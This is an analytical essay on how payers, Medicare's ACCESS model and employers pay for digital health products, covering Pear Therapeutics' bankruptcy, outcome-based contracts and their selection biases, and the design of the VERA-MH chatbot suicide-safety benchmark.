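Pear Therapeutics' early figures for investors included "covered lives", the number of people whose health plan would in principle pay for its products. The company treated this number as a proxy for how often it would get paid. For 2021, it reported more than 31.7 million covered lives and over 14,000 prescriptions, of which patients filled about 51%. In spring 2022, it dropped the count and began publishing the payment rate itself, according to MedTech Dive. Doctors had written 9,200 prescriptions in the first quarter. Patients filled about 57% of them, and payers paid for about half of those filled, at an average price of $1,353. Payers therefore paid for roughly 2,600 prescriptions, or 28% of those written.

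Another company, Akili, did far worse with its video game for children with attention deficit disorder. Payers reimbursed 3% of its 4,558 prescriptions in 2022, and families paid for 94% themselves, according to AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*.

In 2022 Pear took in $12.7 million, mostly from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes. *Pear Therapeutics' Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023) compares this with $48 million of research costs and $79.6 million for selling and administration. In April 2023 Pear filed for bankruptcy and cut 170 jobs, 92% of its staff (Ravindranath, 2023). A month later its assets sold at auction in four parts for $6 million, according to BioWorld.

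Corey McCann, Pear's founder and chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that payers can deny payment for treatments that are necessary, effective and cost-saving. He also mentioned difficult market conditions. His complaint about payers is fair, but it can't explain the bankruptcy. Pear's apps brought in $10.4 million in 2022. If the first quarter's fill and payment rates held all year, payment for every filled prescription would have raised that to about $21 million. Payment for every prescription that doctors wrote would have raised it to about $36 million, still far below the almost $128 million that Pear was spending.

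*Prescription Digital Therapeutics for Substance Use Disorder in Primary Care* describes a pilot in two Washington State clinics, which had help from health coaches. Clinicians prescribed reSET or reSET-O to 14 of the 1,552 patients in the main group, or 0.9%. McCann might answer that doctors would have prescribed far more if they had been sure of coverage, and perhaps they would have, but the pilot is some evidence against it.

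### What payers wanted to know

The FDA asked whether an app did what its maker said it did, while payers want to know what the app adds to the care they already buy and how it changes the total bill. Makers, payers and researchers discussed this difference in December 2024 at the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Prescription Digital Therapeutics* meeting. Payers complained of small studies, short follow-up, missing control groups and trials that failed some of their main endpoints. One explanation at the meeting was that investors want a product on the market quickly, so makers run only the study that the FDA needs.

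Payers also seem to have required more of software than of other treatments. Tai and colleagues note that even when apps had FDA approval and efficacy studies, payers also asked for comparisons with other mental health care and a calculated return on investment.

The results payers can most easily find in their own claims data are fewer hospital admissions and emergency visits. These are real outcome metrics, and few patients want to be in hospital. But if someone who was never in hospital gives up cocaine and keeps a job, they have gained a great deal, and the payer will find no saving in the claims data. On this point the regulator's endpoint was closer to the patient's interest than the purchaser's was.

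Pear tried to supply what payers asked for. Muoio's *Pear's reSET-O for opioid use disorder saves payers $2,150 per patient* reported on a company-funded study in which 351 reSET-O patients cost $2,150 less per head over six months. *Reduced Healthcare Resource Utilization in Patients with Opioid Use Disorder* (Velez, Anastassopoulos and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Pear's chief medical officer, followed patients for 12 months and found fewer inpatient stays but no significant change in emergency visits. For reSET, *Digital Mental Health* cites a study with no control group that found a 50% fall in hospital encounters over six months and a saving of $3,591 per patient.

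These figures have no control group, so they have the same weakness as AbEM's questionnaires, and the resulting bias can be large. Suppose that people with an addiction have a 20% chance of a hospital stay in any half-year, regardless of treatment. If doctors tend to prescribe the app just after a hospital stay, perhaps 40% of its users will have had one in the previous six months. In the next six months the figure would drop back to 20%, so hospital stays would halve even if the app did nothing.

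The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER, 2020), an independent body that assesses treatments, called for randomised trials or good comparative studies of reSET-O and two similar products. It judged two uncontrolled studies of reSET-O to be at high risk of bias. A Medicaid plan in North Carolina quoted that judgement in its guidance and added that few studies looked at reSET-O outside a clinic, on a patient's own phone. This was a reasonable concern, because the pivotal trial had used a desktop version.

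### No results, no payment in Massachusetts

MassHealth, the Medicaid programme of Massachusetts, was the first in the country to cover a prescription digital therapeutic. It made reSET and reSET-O available with no copayment and, according to MassHealth (2021), doctors did not need its prior authorisation to prescribe them. It protected itself with a performance-based contract.

Paul Jeffrey, MassHealth's former senior director of pharmacy, described the contract in AJMC's *Payer Perspectives on Prescription Digital Therapeutics for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025). Pear had to meet targets for enrolment and for three outcomes: hospital stays, emergency visits and detoxification episodes. If it missed them, MassHealth paid nothing. MassHealth and Pear do not seem to have published the target figures. Oklahoma signed a similar agreement in 2022 and disclosed neither the benchmarks nor the payment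 terms, according to OPEN MINDS's *Oklahoma Medicaid Launches Value-Based Agreement for Pear Therapeutics Prescription Digital Addiction Treatment*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the targets were in either state.

By Jeffrey's account, Pear's app saved MassHealth more than it cost. MassHealth compared its spending on the first 300 patients with its spending on the same patients before treatment, and found it was $722,000 lower, or about $2,400 per patient. Jeffrey doesn't say whether this saving is net of the app's price. If it isn't, a price of around $1,350 would leave a saving of about $1,050 per patient. Pear's bankruptcy then stopped the analysis of a second group of patients.

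In many ways, MassHealth did what a purchaser should. It chose outcomes over minutes of use, checked them in its own data, put the risk on the vendor and gave patients access while it evaluated the app. But a before-and-after comparison has the flaw described above, which favours the vendor in a contract because MassHealth could owe the full price for a useless app. Comparing the 300 with similar patients who hadn't yet been offered the app would have protected the state much better.

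The targets also left out anyone who never started using the product. Jeffrey names language as a large barrier for Medicaid members, many of whom speak Spanish, Haitian Creole or Vietnamese. An English-only app can meet every target among its users while doing nothing for members who don't understand English.

### Medicare pays for the supply of an app

Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, had legal difficulty covering software because the statute has no general category for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, partly solved this by letting clinicians bill for digital mental-health treatment under new codes from January 2025. G0552 covers supplying an FDA-cleared device and getting the patient started, while G0553 and G0554 cover the clinician's time managing the treatment each month. The app has to accompany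 other mental health care.

This arrangement makes the clinic the purchaser. It has to choose an app, negotiate the price with the maker and hope that Medicare's payment covers it. Participants at the Duke-Margolis meeting disliked this, and also pointed out that such codes pay a set amount regardless of how good the product is. FDA clearance is the only test of quality, so a clinic earns the same for supplying an app whether the patient recovers or hardly opens it.

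### ACCESS pays for measured results

CMS went much further with ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year experiment that began on 5 July 2026. Organisations that use technology to treat chronic illness get a fixed yearly sum per patient, but whether they get all of it depends on the patients' results. The sums and main targets below come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* and apply until the end of 2027.

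| Track | First year | Later years | Main targets after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic risk | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure under 130 or down by 15; body mass index under 30 or weight down by 5%; blood sugar and cholesterol targets for patients with those problems |
| Established heart, kidney and metabolic disease | $420 | $210 | Much the same, with separate blood sugar targets for diabetes |
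| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None | A minimum improvement on a questionnaire about pain and function, with pain intensity not much worse |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 | Depression score (PHQ-9) down by 5 and anxiety score (GAD-7) down by 4; a score that starts below 10 must stay there |

A patient counts as a success only after meeting every target that applies, with all the measurements sent in on time. CMS divides the number of successes by the number of patients enrolled, and the organisation earns the full amount if the result is 50% or more. Below that, it earns a fraction of the full amount equal to the success rate divided by 50%, but never less than half the full amount, according to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*.

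CMS can also cut the payment by up to 25% if more than 10% of patients get certain duplicate services elsewhere, such as a new psychiatric evaluation. CMS applies only the larger of the two cuts.

Suppose a clinic enrols 200 people with depression or anxiety and 80 of them meet all their targets. Medicare's share of the $180 is 80%, or $144, and the patient owes the other $36 unless the clinic waives it. Medicare pays $12 a month for six months, or $72 in total, and holds back the rest. The success rate is 40%, so the clinic has earned 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the $144, which is $115.20. CMS sends the remaining $43.20 after the year ends. For all 200 patients, the clinic gets $23,040 from Medicare out of a possible $28,800.

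Under ACCESS, a provider earns at most $180 for a year of depression care, clinicians included, far less than Pear's average price of $1,353 for a single course of software. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* quotes a disappointed provider on the low payments, and adds that participants can't bill Medicare's normal fees for the same patients while the ACCESS treatment lasts. CMS presumably wants prices that only cheap, largely automated care can meet.

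### Which patients are worth enrolling

When a clinic's success rate is between 25% and 50%, Medicare's total payment in the depression track is $288 times the number of successes, regardless of how many patients are enrolled. Eighty successes bring in $23,040, and an extra patient who doesn't improve adds nothing. If a year of care costs the clinic $100 per patient, it can expect to lose money on anyone with less than about a 35% chance of success, not counting the patient's own $36 payment.

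The incentive changes when a clinic's success rate is above 50%, because an extra patient then brings in $144 whatever the outcome. The clinic can take difficult cases without reducing its payments until its rate gets close to that threshold. Below 25%, every patient brings in $72 and improvement earns nothing extra, though CMS may expel an organisation with such a low rate.

Patients who drop out are the least profitable for a clinic. CMS excludes patients who move away or lose eligibility from the calculation, but it counts those who quit or can't be reached as failures. In the example, someone who leaves after two months brings in two payments of $12, lowers the success rate for the whole group and leaves the clinic about $100 worse off than if that person had never enrolled. A careful clinic would therefore hesitate to enroll patients with no fixed address, an unreliable phone or a history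 of abandoning treatment.

Patients with several problems are unattractive to the clinic for a different reason. In the early-risk track, everyone has to meet the blood pressure and weight targets, and people with high cholesterol and prediabetes have to meet two more. If the chance of meeting each target is 80% and the chances are independent, a patient with two targets has a 64% chance of meeting both, and a patient with four has a 41% chance of meeting them all. The real gap is probably smaller, since a patient who takes the pills and loses weight tends to improve on everything. The clinic earns at most $360 for either patient, of which Medicare pays $288.

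The ideal recruit has a systolic blood pressure of 131 and no other health problems. That person counts as a success if the reading falls by two points, which is well within normal day-to-day variation.

CMS says it set targets relative to each patient's starting point so that organisations would have less reason to avoid people who are far from healthy. A patient who starts at 160, for example, only has to reach 145. That should work quite well for severity on a single measure. Very high readings also tend to fall on their own, which makes these patients even more attractive to organisations. CMS will publish each organisation's results adjusted for risk, but the payment formula adjusts for risk only through the personal targets.

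An organisation that picks its patients would also be hard to catch, because it need not turn anyone away. Patients can sign up directly and organisations may advertise to them, so an organisation can select patients by running advertisements that appeal to organised people with mildly raised blood pressure.

Maine's experience gives good reason to expect some of this in practice. In the 1990s, the state tied the funding of its addiction-treatment providers to their results. Yujing Shen, a health-services researcher, later compared the providers' state-funded clients with Medicaid clients outside the scheme, and found that the most severe drug users became a smaller share of the state-funded group. ACCESS is too new for a similar study, as its first patients won't finish their 12 months until July 2027.

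Organisations could also exploit a rule on timing. CMS originally wanted final measurements at the end of the year even from patients who had reached their targets earlier, to check that the improvement had lasted. Under the current rules, an organisation in the depression or pain track can report success up to 180 days early, and a later relapse doesn't cancel it. Because depression scores go up and down, a clinic that gave its patients the questionnaire every month from day 185 could submit each patient's first good score. CMS does collect the later scores for monitoring and audits, so it could at least detect the pattern.

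### Did the payers' caution help patients?

Assessments from 2025 and 2026 have done little to settle the question since Pear collapsed. In May 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute assessed apps and online services for depression and anxiety. AJMC's interviewer said the report suggested net savings per member, and Jeffrey replied that a payer should check such projections against its own patients before believing them. *Digital Mental Health* faults the real-world evidence for reSET on several grounds, including the lack of a control group and the 48% of patients who didn't complete the treatment. *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, a 2025 review, describes payers as torn between possible long-term savings and the immediate cost of a product that may not work. It also reports that Oklahoma's Medicaid programme became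 wary after Pear's bankruptcy because it was unsure whether the makers would survive.

In *Coverage Policies, Benefit Routes, and Public Financial Terms for Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, Lakhan (2026) examined 22 product families and warns that labeling a product simply as covered or not covered can obscure who actually pays. Pear's figure of 31.7 million covered lives is an example.

Makers answer that the treatments work and that payers are slow. After Pear's bankruptcy, Akili's Martucci told AIS Health that not every company would succeed but that the need for validated digital treatments was as great as ever. Jeffrey, from the payers' side, partly agrees and thinks doubts about these products often reflect unfamiliarity more than real gaps in the evidence.

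Payers' caution was probably more justified for some products than for others. Pear developed an app for schizophrenia with the drug company Novartis, and in a trial with 112 patients it did no better than a placebo app on any measure. After that, payers had some reason to be suspicious of Pear's other claims. They were also right to doubt the promised savings from reSET-O, which rested on weak comparisons. Their caution looks most harmful in the case of reSET, because a randomised trial had shown a large difference in abstinence and people addicted to stimulants have few other treatments. Payers who thought $1,353 was too much could have offered less.

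Insurers' refusals to pay also took time to harm patients. Patients whose prescriptions were filled but not covered presumably still received the product, at Pear's expense. They lost access mainly in April 2023, when Pear suspended new prescriptions, and by then Pear's own spending had damaged the company at least as much as the refusals had.

A randomised trial that followed patients through their insurance claims would have served everyone, since it could measure abstinence and hospital stays in the same people. Pear had the patients for such a trial, and MassHealth had the claims. CMS has built something like this into ACCESS. According to the *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to enrol to a control group that keeps its normal Medicare care. But ACCESS doesn't cover addiction, so the experiment won't show what Pear's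 apps were worth.

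## Employers' health programmes: paying for engagement or for outcomes

American employers pay for much of their workers' health care, and over the past decade they have added digital programmes such as video therapy, diabetes coaching and exercises for back pain. Unlike a German insurer, an employer can refuse a product, negotiate the price from the first day and write its own measure of success into the contract. But it often can't tell whether a programme made anyone healthier, so it pays for use instead.

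### Paying per employee, per user or per result

In the simplest contract, the employer pays a monthly fee for every eligible member, whether or not they use the programme. At $2 a month, covering 10,000 employees costs $240,000 a year. Under a fee per engaged member, the employer pays a higher rate but only for people who take part. At $50 a month, the bill is the same $240,000 if 400 employees use the programme, and half that if 200 do. In a performance-based contract, like the one between MassHealth and Pear, payment depends on results, which can mean better health or lower costs but, confusingly, can also mean engagement.

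The Peterson Center on Healthcare founded the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) in 2023 to evaluate health technology. For its January playbook on performance-based contracting, PHTI (2026) interviewed more than 50 employers, health plans, vendors and advisers. Many of the contracts they described use a *clawback*, in which the employer pays in full up front and the vendor must return some of the money if it misses a target. Vendors rarely return the money as the contract requires. The two sides argue over the results, and any money owed usually becomes a discount on future bills, which is worth little to an employer that wants to leave the vendor.

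Contracts also define "engaged" in very different ways. Some count anyone who creates an account or downloads the app. Others count logins, combine several kinds of activity into an index, or require sessions with a clinician. Kate McIntosh of Health New England, a health plan, told PHTI about a vendor that gets paid only for people who use its app daily at least 80% of the time. She had also seen vendors count a person as engaged for picking up the phone once.

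### Why employers struggle to check results

PHTI prefers measures that doctors already trust, such as laboratory blood tests and professionally administered PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires for depression and anxiety. It advises against using surveys that vendors design themselves and against counting patients who tell the vendor they no longer intend to have surgery. A vendor can use that count to calculate a large saving on operations that might never have happened.

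Even when the measure is good, the vendor holds most of the data. It knows who used the programme and how they answered the questionnaires, while an outside administrator often holds the employer's insurance claims. Nathan Counts of Amtrak, the railway company, told PHTI that vendors do most of the calculations of financial return themselves, using flattering assumptions that Amtrak can't check.

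Outcomes are also slow to measure. Some blood test results arrive only every three to six months, and savings may take years to appear, but most purchasers want an answer within one to three years. Many employees will have changed jobs by then.

Small employers also have too few patients to measure success rates reliably. Suppose 25 employees stay in a programme that helps half of such people on average. By chance alone, their success rate will usually fall between 30% and 70%, so the programme would have about an even chance of missing a 50% target.

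A large company can overcome some of this. AT&T's own actuaries check vendors' figures against its claims data, and the company scores each vendor every year before deciding whether to renew, but few employers have actuaries. Suzanne Usaj of the Wonderful Company said the company was excited about performance-based contracts at first, but became more cautious when it couldn't keep up with validating the results.

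### The case for paying for engagement

Nobody benefits from a programme they don't use, and a fee per engaged member at least stops an employer from paying for one that its staff ignore. Engagement figures also arrive quickly, so an employer that learns in the first month that hardly anyone has signed up can change the invitation then, without waiting for a year of health results.

Engagement is also easier to attribute to the vendor than outcomes are. A vendor clearly provided the five therapy sessions an employee attended. It may also have helped if the employee's depression then lifts, but depression often lifts by itself.

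Some employers mainly want to improve access. BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer whose workers are mostly paid by the hour, wanted to make mental health care affordable and easy to reach. It put more weight on upfront fees and held the vendor to targets for enrolment and use, checked against its own claims. That seems sensible, because there is already good evidence that therapy works, and people who can't get it are likely to benefit from it. Employers pay doctors by the visit for much the same reason. The argument is much weaker for a product whose effect is unknown, because use then shows only that people like it.

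### Counting only the people who stay

Vendors often report how much their users improved. Such a figure can be accurate and still be almost useless for judging the product, because people who keep using a health programme differ from those who leave.

Suppose an employer offers a coaching app to 1,000 employees with type 2 diabetes. Doctors usually track blood sugar with HbA1c, a blood test whose result is a percentage that reflects the average level over the past two or three months. Without the app, HbA1c would fall by one percentage point over the next four months for half of the employees, perhaps because of a new drug or a better diet, and rise by one point for the rest.

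People who are doing well are more likely to keep using the app, so suppose that 320 of the 500 improvers use it for the full four months, but only 80 of the other 500 do. Suppose also that the app helps slightly, lowering HbA1c by 0.1 points in everyone who stays.

| Group | People | Average change without the app | Average change with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed for four months | 400 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
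| Left early or never started | 600 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Everyone offered the app | 1,000 | 0 | −0.04 |

The app lowered HbA1c by only 0.1 points in employees who kept using it, and by 0.04 points across everyone who was offered it. Yet the vendor can truthfully report that its users' HbA1c fell by 0.7 points, a change most doctors would welcome. It can also report a gap of 1.1 points between those users and the employees who left or never started.

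### The Illinois experiment

A trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign measured this kind of bias. Jones, Molitor and Reif (*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*) invited 12,459 employees to join a study in 2016. After the 4,834 who joined had completed a survey, the researchers randomly selected 3,300 to be offered a wellness programme and kept the other 1,534 out of it as a control group.

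The programme was fairly typical. It began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, followed by activities such as exercise classes and stress management. Employees could take part during paid working hours and earn up to $650 over two years. In the first year, 56% of those offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire, which a vendor would probably call good engagement.

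A vendor might then have compared these participants with the employees who didn't take up the same offer. Participants went to the campus gym an average of 7.4 times a year and non-participants 3.8 times, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. But the whole group offered the programme averaged 5.8 visits, and the control group averaged 5.9. The programme had apparently attracted people who already went to the gym more often, without increasing gym visits.

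Other outcomes show the same contrast. The last column of the table gives the programme's estimated effect on the employees who took part, calculated by adjusting the randomised comparison for those who never did.

| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Everyone offered the programme compared with the control group | Estimated effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
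| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $11 higher | $18 higher |
| Ran in a local marathon event | 5.9 points higher | 0.2 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Left the university's employment | 8.0 points lower | 1.3 points lower | 2.2 points lower |
| Had ever had a health screening | 7.3 points higher | 3.9 points higher | 6.0 points higher |

All the differences in the first column of results are statistically significant, but in the randomised comparisons only the difference in screening is. Across 42 outcomes, Jones and colleagues found just two clear effects in the first year: more employees had had a screening, and more believed that management cared about their health and safety.

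Most of the apparent saving existed before the programme started. In the 13 months before the study, future participants cost $115 a month less than future non-participants. After the researchers controlled for a long list of earlier differences, participants still seemed to cost $104 a month less, a saving that the randomised data rule out with 99% confidence. This matters for employers because a vendor that compares users with "matched" non-users makes the same kind of adjustment, usually with less information.

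The trial doesn't rule out that wellness programmes can save money. Its estimate of medical spending is imprecise enough to allow a saving of up to $2.61 for every dollar spent, though it excludes the $3.27 reported in an influential 2010 review. The trial also tested a university's screenings and classes, which differ from a specialised app for people who are already ill. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, by Reif, Chan and colleagues, found no significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol, weight or other physical measurements after two years. It also found that 92.2% of the employees offered the programme had a regular doctor, compared with 86.1% of the control group, which may bring some benefit in later years.

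An employer could profit from such a programme even if nobody became healthier, because participants cost less to insure. Jones and colleagues calculate that raising participants' share of the workforce by 4.3 percentage points would cover the programme's whole cost. They found no effect on who stayed at the university after 30 months, but they couldn't study who applied for jobs there.

Rewards for taking part can also hurt the employees who don't. American law allows rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health cover, a limit of more than $5,000 for an average family plan in 2017. In Illinois, non-participants were more likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter of employees and had higher medical costs. If an employer funds the rewards through higher premiums, poorer and sicker employees may pay for rewards that go to healthier colleagues.

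### The dispute over diabetes apps

Diabetes programmes were among the first digital products that employers bought in large numbers. In March 2024, PHTI's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), which assessed eight companies' products for type 2 diabetes, started a public dispute about these programmes.

PHTI reviewed 69 articles and ran no trials of its own. It found ten studies that compared HbA1c between users of a digital product and people who had only their usual care. It looked for a difference of at least 0.5 points, a common threshold for a change that matters to patients. Metformin, a standard diabetes drug, lowers HbA1c by about 1.1 points at its highest doses.

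Users' HbA1c fell by between 0.63 and 3.2 points, while with usual care it mostly fell by between 0.28 and 2.0. The products therefore accounted for only a small part of users' improvement, usually between 0.23 and 0.60 points. As PHTI describes it, the study behind the 0.60 figure compared frequent users with people in usual care, so even that figure may partly reflect differences between people who keep using a product and those who stop. In a randomised trial of Livongo, Teladoc's product, a benefit at six months had disappeared by twelve.

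Two results were much better. In a trial of 40 people who were just starting insulin, the digital product added 1.2 points. Virta, which puts patients on a very low-carbohydrate diet, achieved a difference of 1.3 points after one year and 1.2 after two. But Virta's patients had chosen this demanding diet instead of being assigned to it at random, so PHTI recommended more research alongside wider use.

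PHTI then estimated that apps with coaching save about $109 a year in health spending per patient, while the products cost an average of $64 a month, or $768 a year. It based the savings on the 0.37-point fall in HbA1c in the Livongo trial and on earlier research that linked each one-point fall to a 1.7% fall in a patient's total health spending, which averages $17,335 a year under commercial insurance.

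PHTI put the net cost at $484 per user per year. That is less than $768 minus $109, so PHTI's model must include another saving, perhaps the test strips that some vendors supply. On these assumptions, an app would have to lower HbA1c by about two points more than usual care to pay for itself within a year. For remote monitoring, where doctors bill for reviewing patients' readings, the net cost was $2,002.

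#### What the companies replied

The companies responded within days, in Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*. Teladoc and Perry Health each reported an average fall of 2.9 points among members who started with an HbA1c of 9% or more. Neither figure has a comparison group, and very high readings tend to fall under any treatment. In the insulin trial, where patients started at an average of 10.8%, HbA1c fell by 3.2 points with the digital product and by 2.0 without it. If Teladoc's members would also have improved by 2.0 points under usual care, its programme accounts for about 0.9 of the 2.9 points. That would still be a worthwhile benefit, and it fits PHTI's view that patients with the highest blood sugar have the most to gain.

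Omada objected that PHTI had judged a broad service by a single number, when only 30% of its members join with raised HbA1c and the rest work on weight, blood pressure or taking their medicines. This is a reasonable complaint about the average, since people whose blood sugar is already under control have little room to improve. But PHTI also looked at weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, and found no meaningful benefit from the coaching apps there either. Given Omada's figure, an employer might also ask why it is paying for a diabetes programme for the other 70%.

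The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, said that PHTI had drawn a sweeping conclusion from few studies and had no endocrinologists among its clinical advisers. The first criticism is a serious one. PHTI gave a single rating to six companies that sell apps with coaching, based on four comparative studies. One tested Teladoc's product, one tested DarioHealth's, and the other two tested products from outside the group. PHTI assumed that Omada, Perry Health, Verily and Vida would perform much like the rest. That assumption may be wrong, but these companies sell to employers on the promise of results, and after more than a decade of heavy investment in the industry they could have supplied better trials.

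The trade group also complained that PHTI had modelled savings and left out published studies of actual spending. Teladoc cited a return of 3.4 times the cost and $180 per participant per month, and said that the actuarial firm Milliman had validated its estimate. If the $180 is a saving, it comes to $2,160 a year, about an eighth of the total cost of an average patient with diabetes. PHTI's model is crude because it derives all savings from HbA1c. But studies of actual spending often compare users with non-users, and the Illinois trial shows how misleading that comparison can be.

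Rami Bailony, who runs the obesity-care company Enara Health, asked why services must both improve health and save money when insurers pay high prices for drugs that work only moderately better than older ones. An employer might reasonably pay $484 a year for a large improvement in an employee's health, but PHTI had found only a small improvement from most of these products.

Virta, the one company with a favourable rating, said PHTI was right to focus on clinical results. PHTI showed that the published evidence didn't justify the price of most of these products, though it didn't show that each of them fails. PHTI reissued the report in July 2026 with the same ratings.

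### Contracts since the dispute

PHTI has continued to assess products, including programmes for opioid addiction, digestive illness, depression and anxiety, according to a reference list from the Peterson Center on Healthcare (2025). Its verdicts have not all been negative. In 2024 it found that digital blood pressure programmes improved control most when they focused on managing medication, according to a summary on Mediformatica.

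In August 2025, PHTI surveyed 309 people who buy digital health products for employers, insurers and health systems. Nearly half said they already used contracts based on performance or risk, and most planned to move to them the next year, according to TechTarget's *Risk-based contracts popular for digital health purchasing*. Some vendors, including Virta and Meru Health, which treats depression and anxiety, advertise that 100% of their fees are at risk. The value of such an offer depends on the test that decides whether the vendor keeps the money.

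PHTI recommends replacing clawbacks with two payments. The employer would pay a modest monthly fee for each engaged member and hold back a performance payment until it has checked the results. An August edition of PHTI's playbook (2026) includes contract templates with suggested terms.

| Term | Diabetes | Depression and anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fees for engaged members | 30% of the contract | 40% |
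| Fees for live sessions | None | 40% |
| Performance payment | 70% | 20% |
| Result that counts | Laboratory HbA1c | PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score |
| Minimum use to count as engaged | Three actions by the member in three months | One live session, two therapy modules or two message exchanges a month |

These definitions of engagement are much better than app downloads, and the diabetes template ties most of the money to an outcome metric. In the depression template, 80% of the money still depends on use, although the template also advises employers to tie a majority of the contract to performance. PHTI explains that many purchasers of mental health care see engagement as a form of performance, and as "more immediate and attributable" than a change in symptoms.

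The weak point is the formula for the performance payment. PHTI divides the number of members who reach the target by the number who stayed engaged for the required time, which it suggests should be four months. The formula therefore excludes everyone who left earlier.

In the example of the 1,000 employees, suppose the target is a half-point fall in HbA1c. Of the 400 people who stayed, 320 reach it, so the vendor earns 80% of the performance payment. With PHTI's 30/70 split and a price of $768 per engaged member, the vendor collects $264,192 of a possible $307,200, or 86%. An app that did nothing would have earned the same amount, because those 320 people would have reached the target anyway. If the vendor had put all its fees at risk on this formula, it would still have kept 80% of them.

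Many purchasers want a stricter definition of engagement, which could make this worse because it would count only the most committed users. Medicare's ACCESS experiment avoids the problem by counting people who quit as failures, but that makes people who seem likely to quit unattractive to enrol. Vendors can also fairly object to a contract that penalises them for every employee who tries an app once and loses interest.

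A comparison group would deal with the problem more directly. PHTI describes a regional health plan that offers new products to some members at random and uses the others as a control group. PHTI thinks employers are unlikely to do this, partly because they don't want to exclude staff. But an employer could offer the programme to everyone and have a randomly chosen half start six months later. Before the second group started, the employer would compare the two groups, including people who never opened the app. A small firm would need to pool its results with others, perhaps through the broker or platform that sells them the programme. The delay would cost vendors some revenue, and they might reasonably ask for a higher performance payment in return.

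Better outcome metrics would still not cover safety. None of the payment measures PHTI suggests for depression depends on whether a service notices that a particular employee is in danger. VERA-MH, a safety test for mental-health chatbots, is meant to fill that gap.

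## VERA-MH: a chatbot safety test written by a company that sells to employers

Spring Health is a New York company that sells mental-health care to employers and health plans, whose employees and members use it for therapy, coaching, medication and, more recently, an AI chat tool. Hawrilenko, one of its managers, writes in *We Need AI Chatbots to Identify Suicide Risk Every Single Time* that the platform supports more than 50 million "covered lives". As with Pear's covered lives, the number who use the service is presumably far smaller.

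Spring Health also led the writing of VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), a free, open-source test of how chatbots respond to adults who may be suicidal. The company therefore paid for the test, chose what it measures, took it, and now recommends it to the employers it sells to. If the test is poor, the people harmed are employees in crisis.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT, and no standard test existed for how a chatbot should respond. In May 2025 Spring Health proposed an open industry benchmark, called itself a "founding contributor" and promised independent governance. It released a first version that October and invited comments for 60 days.

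### How the test works

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current, May 2026 version of the test. The test uses two AI models besides the chatbot being tested. One plays the user, and the other, called the judge, rates the conversation afterwards.

The simulated users come from 100 invented profiles, or *personas*. Clinicians gave 30 a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. Other traits, such as age, money worries, isolation and willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts, were assigned at random. AI models suggested life details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the results. In early versions, the simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. They are now instructed to leave once they expect nothing more useful from the conversation, and many quit in apparent frustration.

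Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The conversations are unscripted, so they differ on every run. Testing whole conversations makes sense because people often mention suicidal thoughts late or in passing, and because a reply that is harmless once can do harm when repeated.

The judge then works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour.

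| Dimension | Best practice | High potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notices remarks that suggest risk, without false alarms | Misses or ignores them |
| Confirms risk | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts or safety | Never clarifies, or steers the user towards saying no |
| Guides to human care | Gives crisis contacts clearly and encourages professional help and company | Gives no crisis contacts, or discourages human help |
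| Supportive conversation | Talks naturally and takes feelings seriously | Shames or dismisses the user, or agrees with harmful thoughts |
| Follows AI boundaries | Reminds the user of an AI's limits | Encourages reliance on AI over people, diagnoses the user or gives harmful information |

The rating "suboptimal but low potential for harm" falls between these two and is for faults such as robotic or repetitive replies. A fourth rating, "not relevant", is for conversations with no sign of risk.

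Within each dimension, the judge answers questions about the most serious failures first. A "yes" sets the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the judge reaches the last question without finding a fault. Developers can therefore see which question their product failed, but one disputed answer can turn the best rating into the worst.

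A full run uses 100 personas, with two conversations per persona and two judgements of each conversation. Each judgement covers five dimensions, so the run produces 2,000 ratings. Belli and colleagues estimate that it costs about $220. They report the result as a grid of 20 percentages showing how often the chatbot got each rating on each dimension, and they give no formula for turning the grid into a score out of 100. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had written in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, the first description of the test, that it would be "unwise to reduce safety to a single score".

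### Whether clinicians agree with the judge

An AI judge is useful only if it rates conversations roughly as a good clinician would, and the first one did not. In an early trial with 15 clinicians and 75 conversations, the judge matched individual clinicians' ratings 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension, and tended to be more lenient. The clinicians also disagreed with each other. The team published these results and then split the rubric into the narrow questions described above.

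The main validation study is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). It used 90 simulated conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the conversations, with three rating each one, and they did not know which chatbot had produced it.

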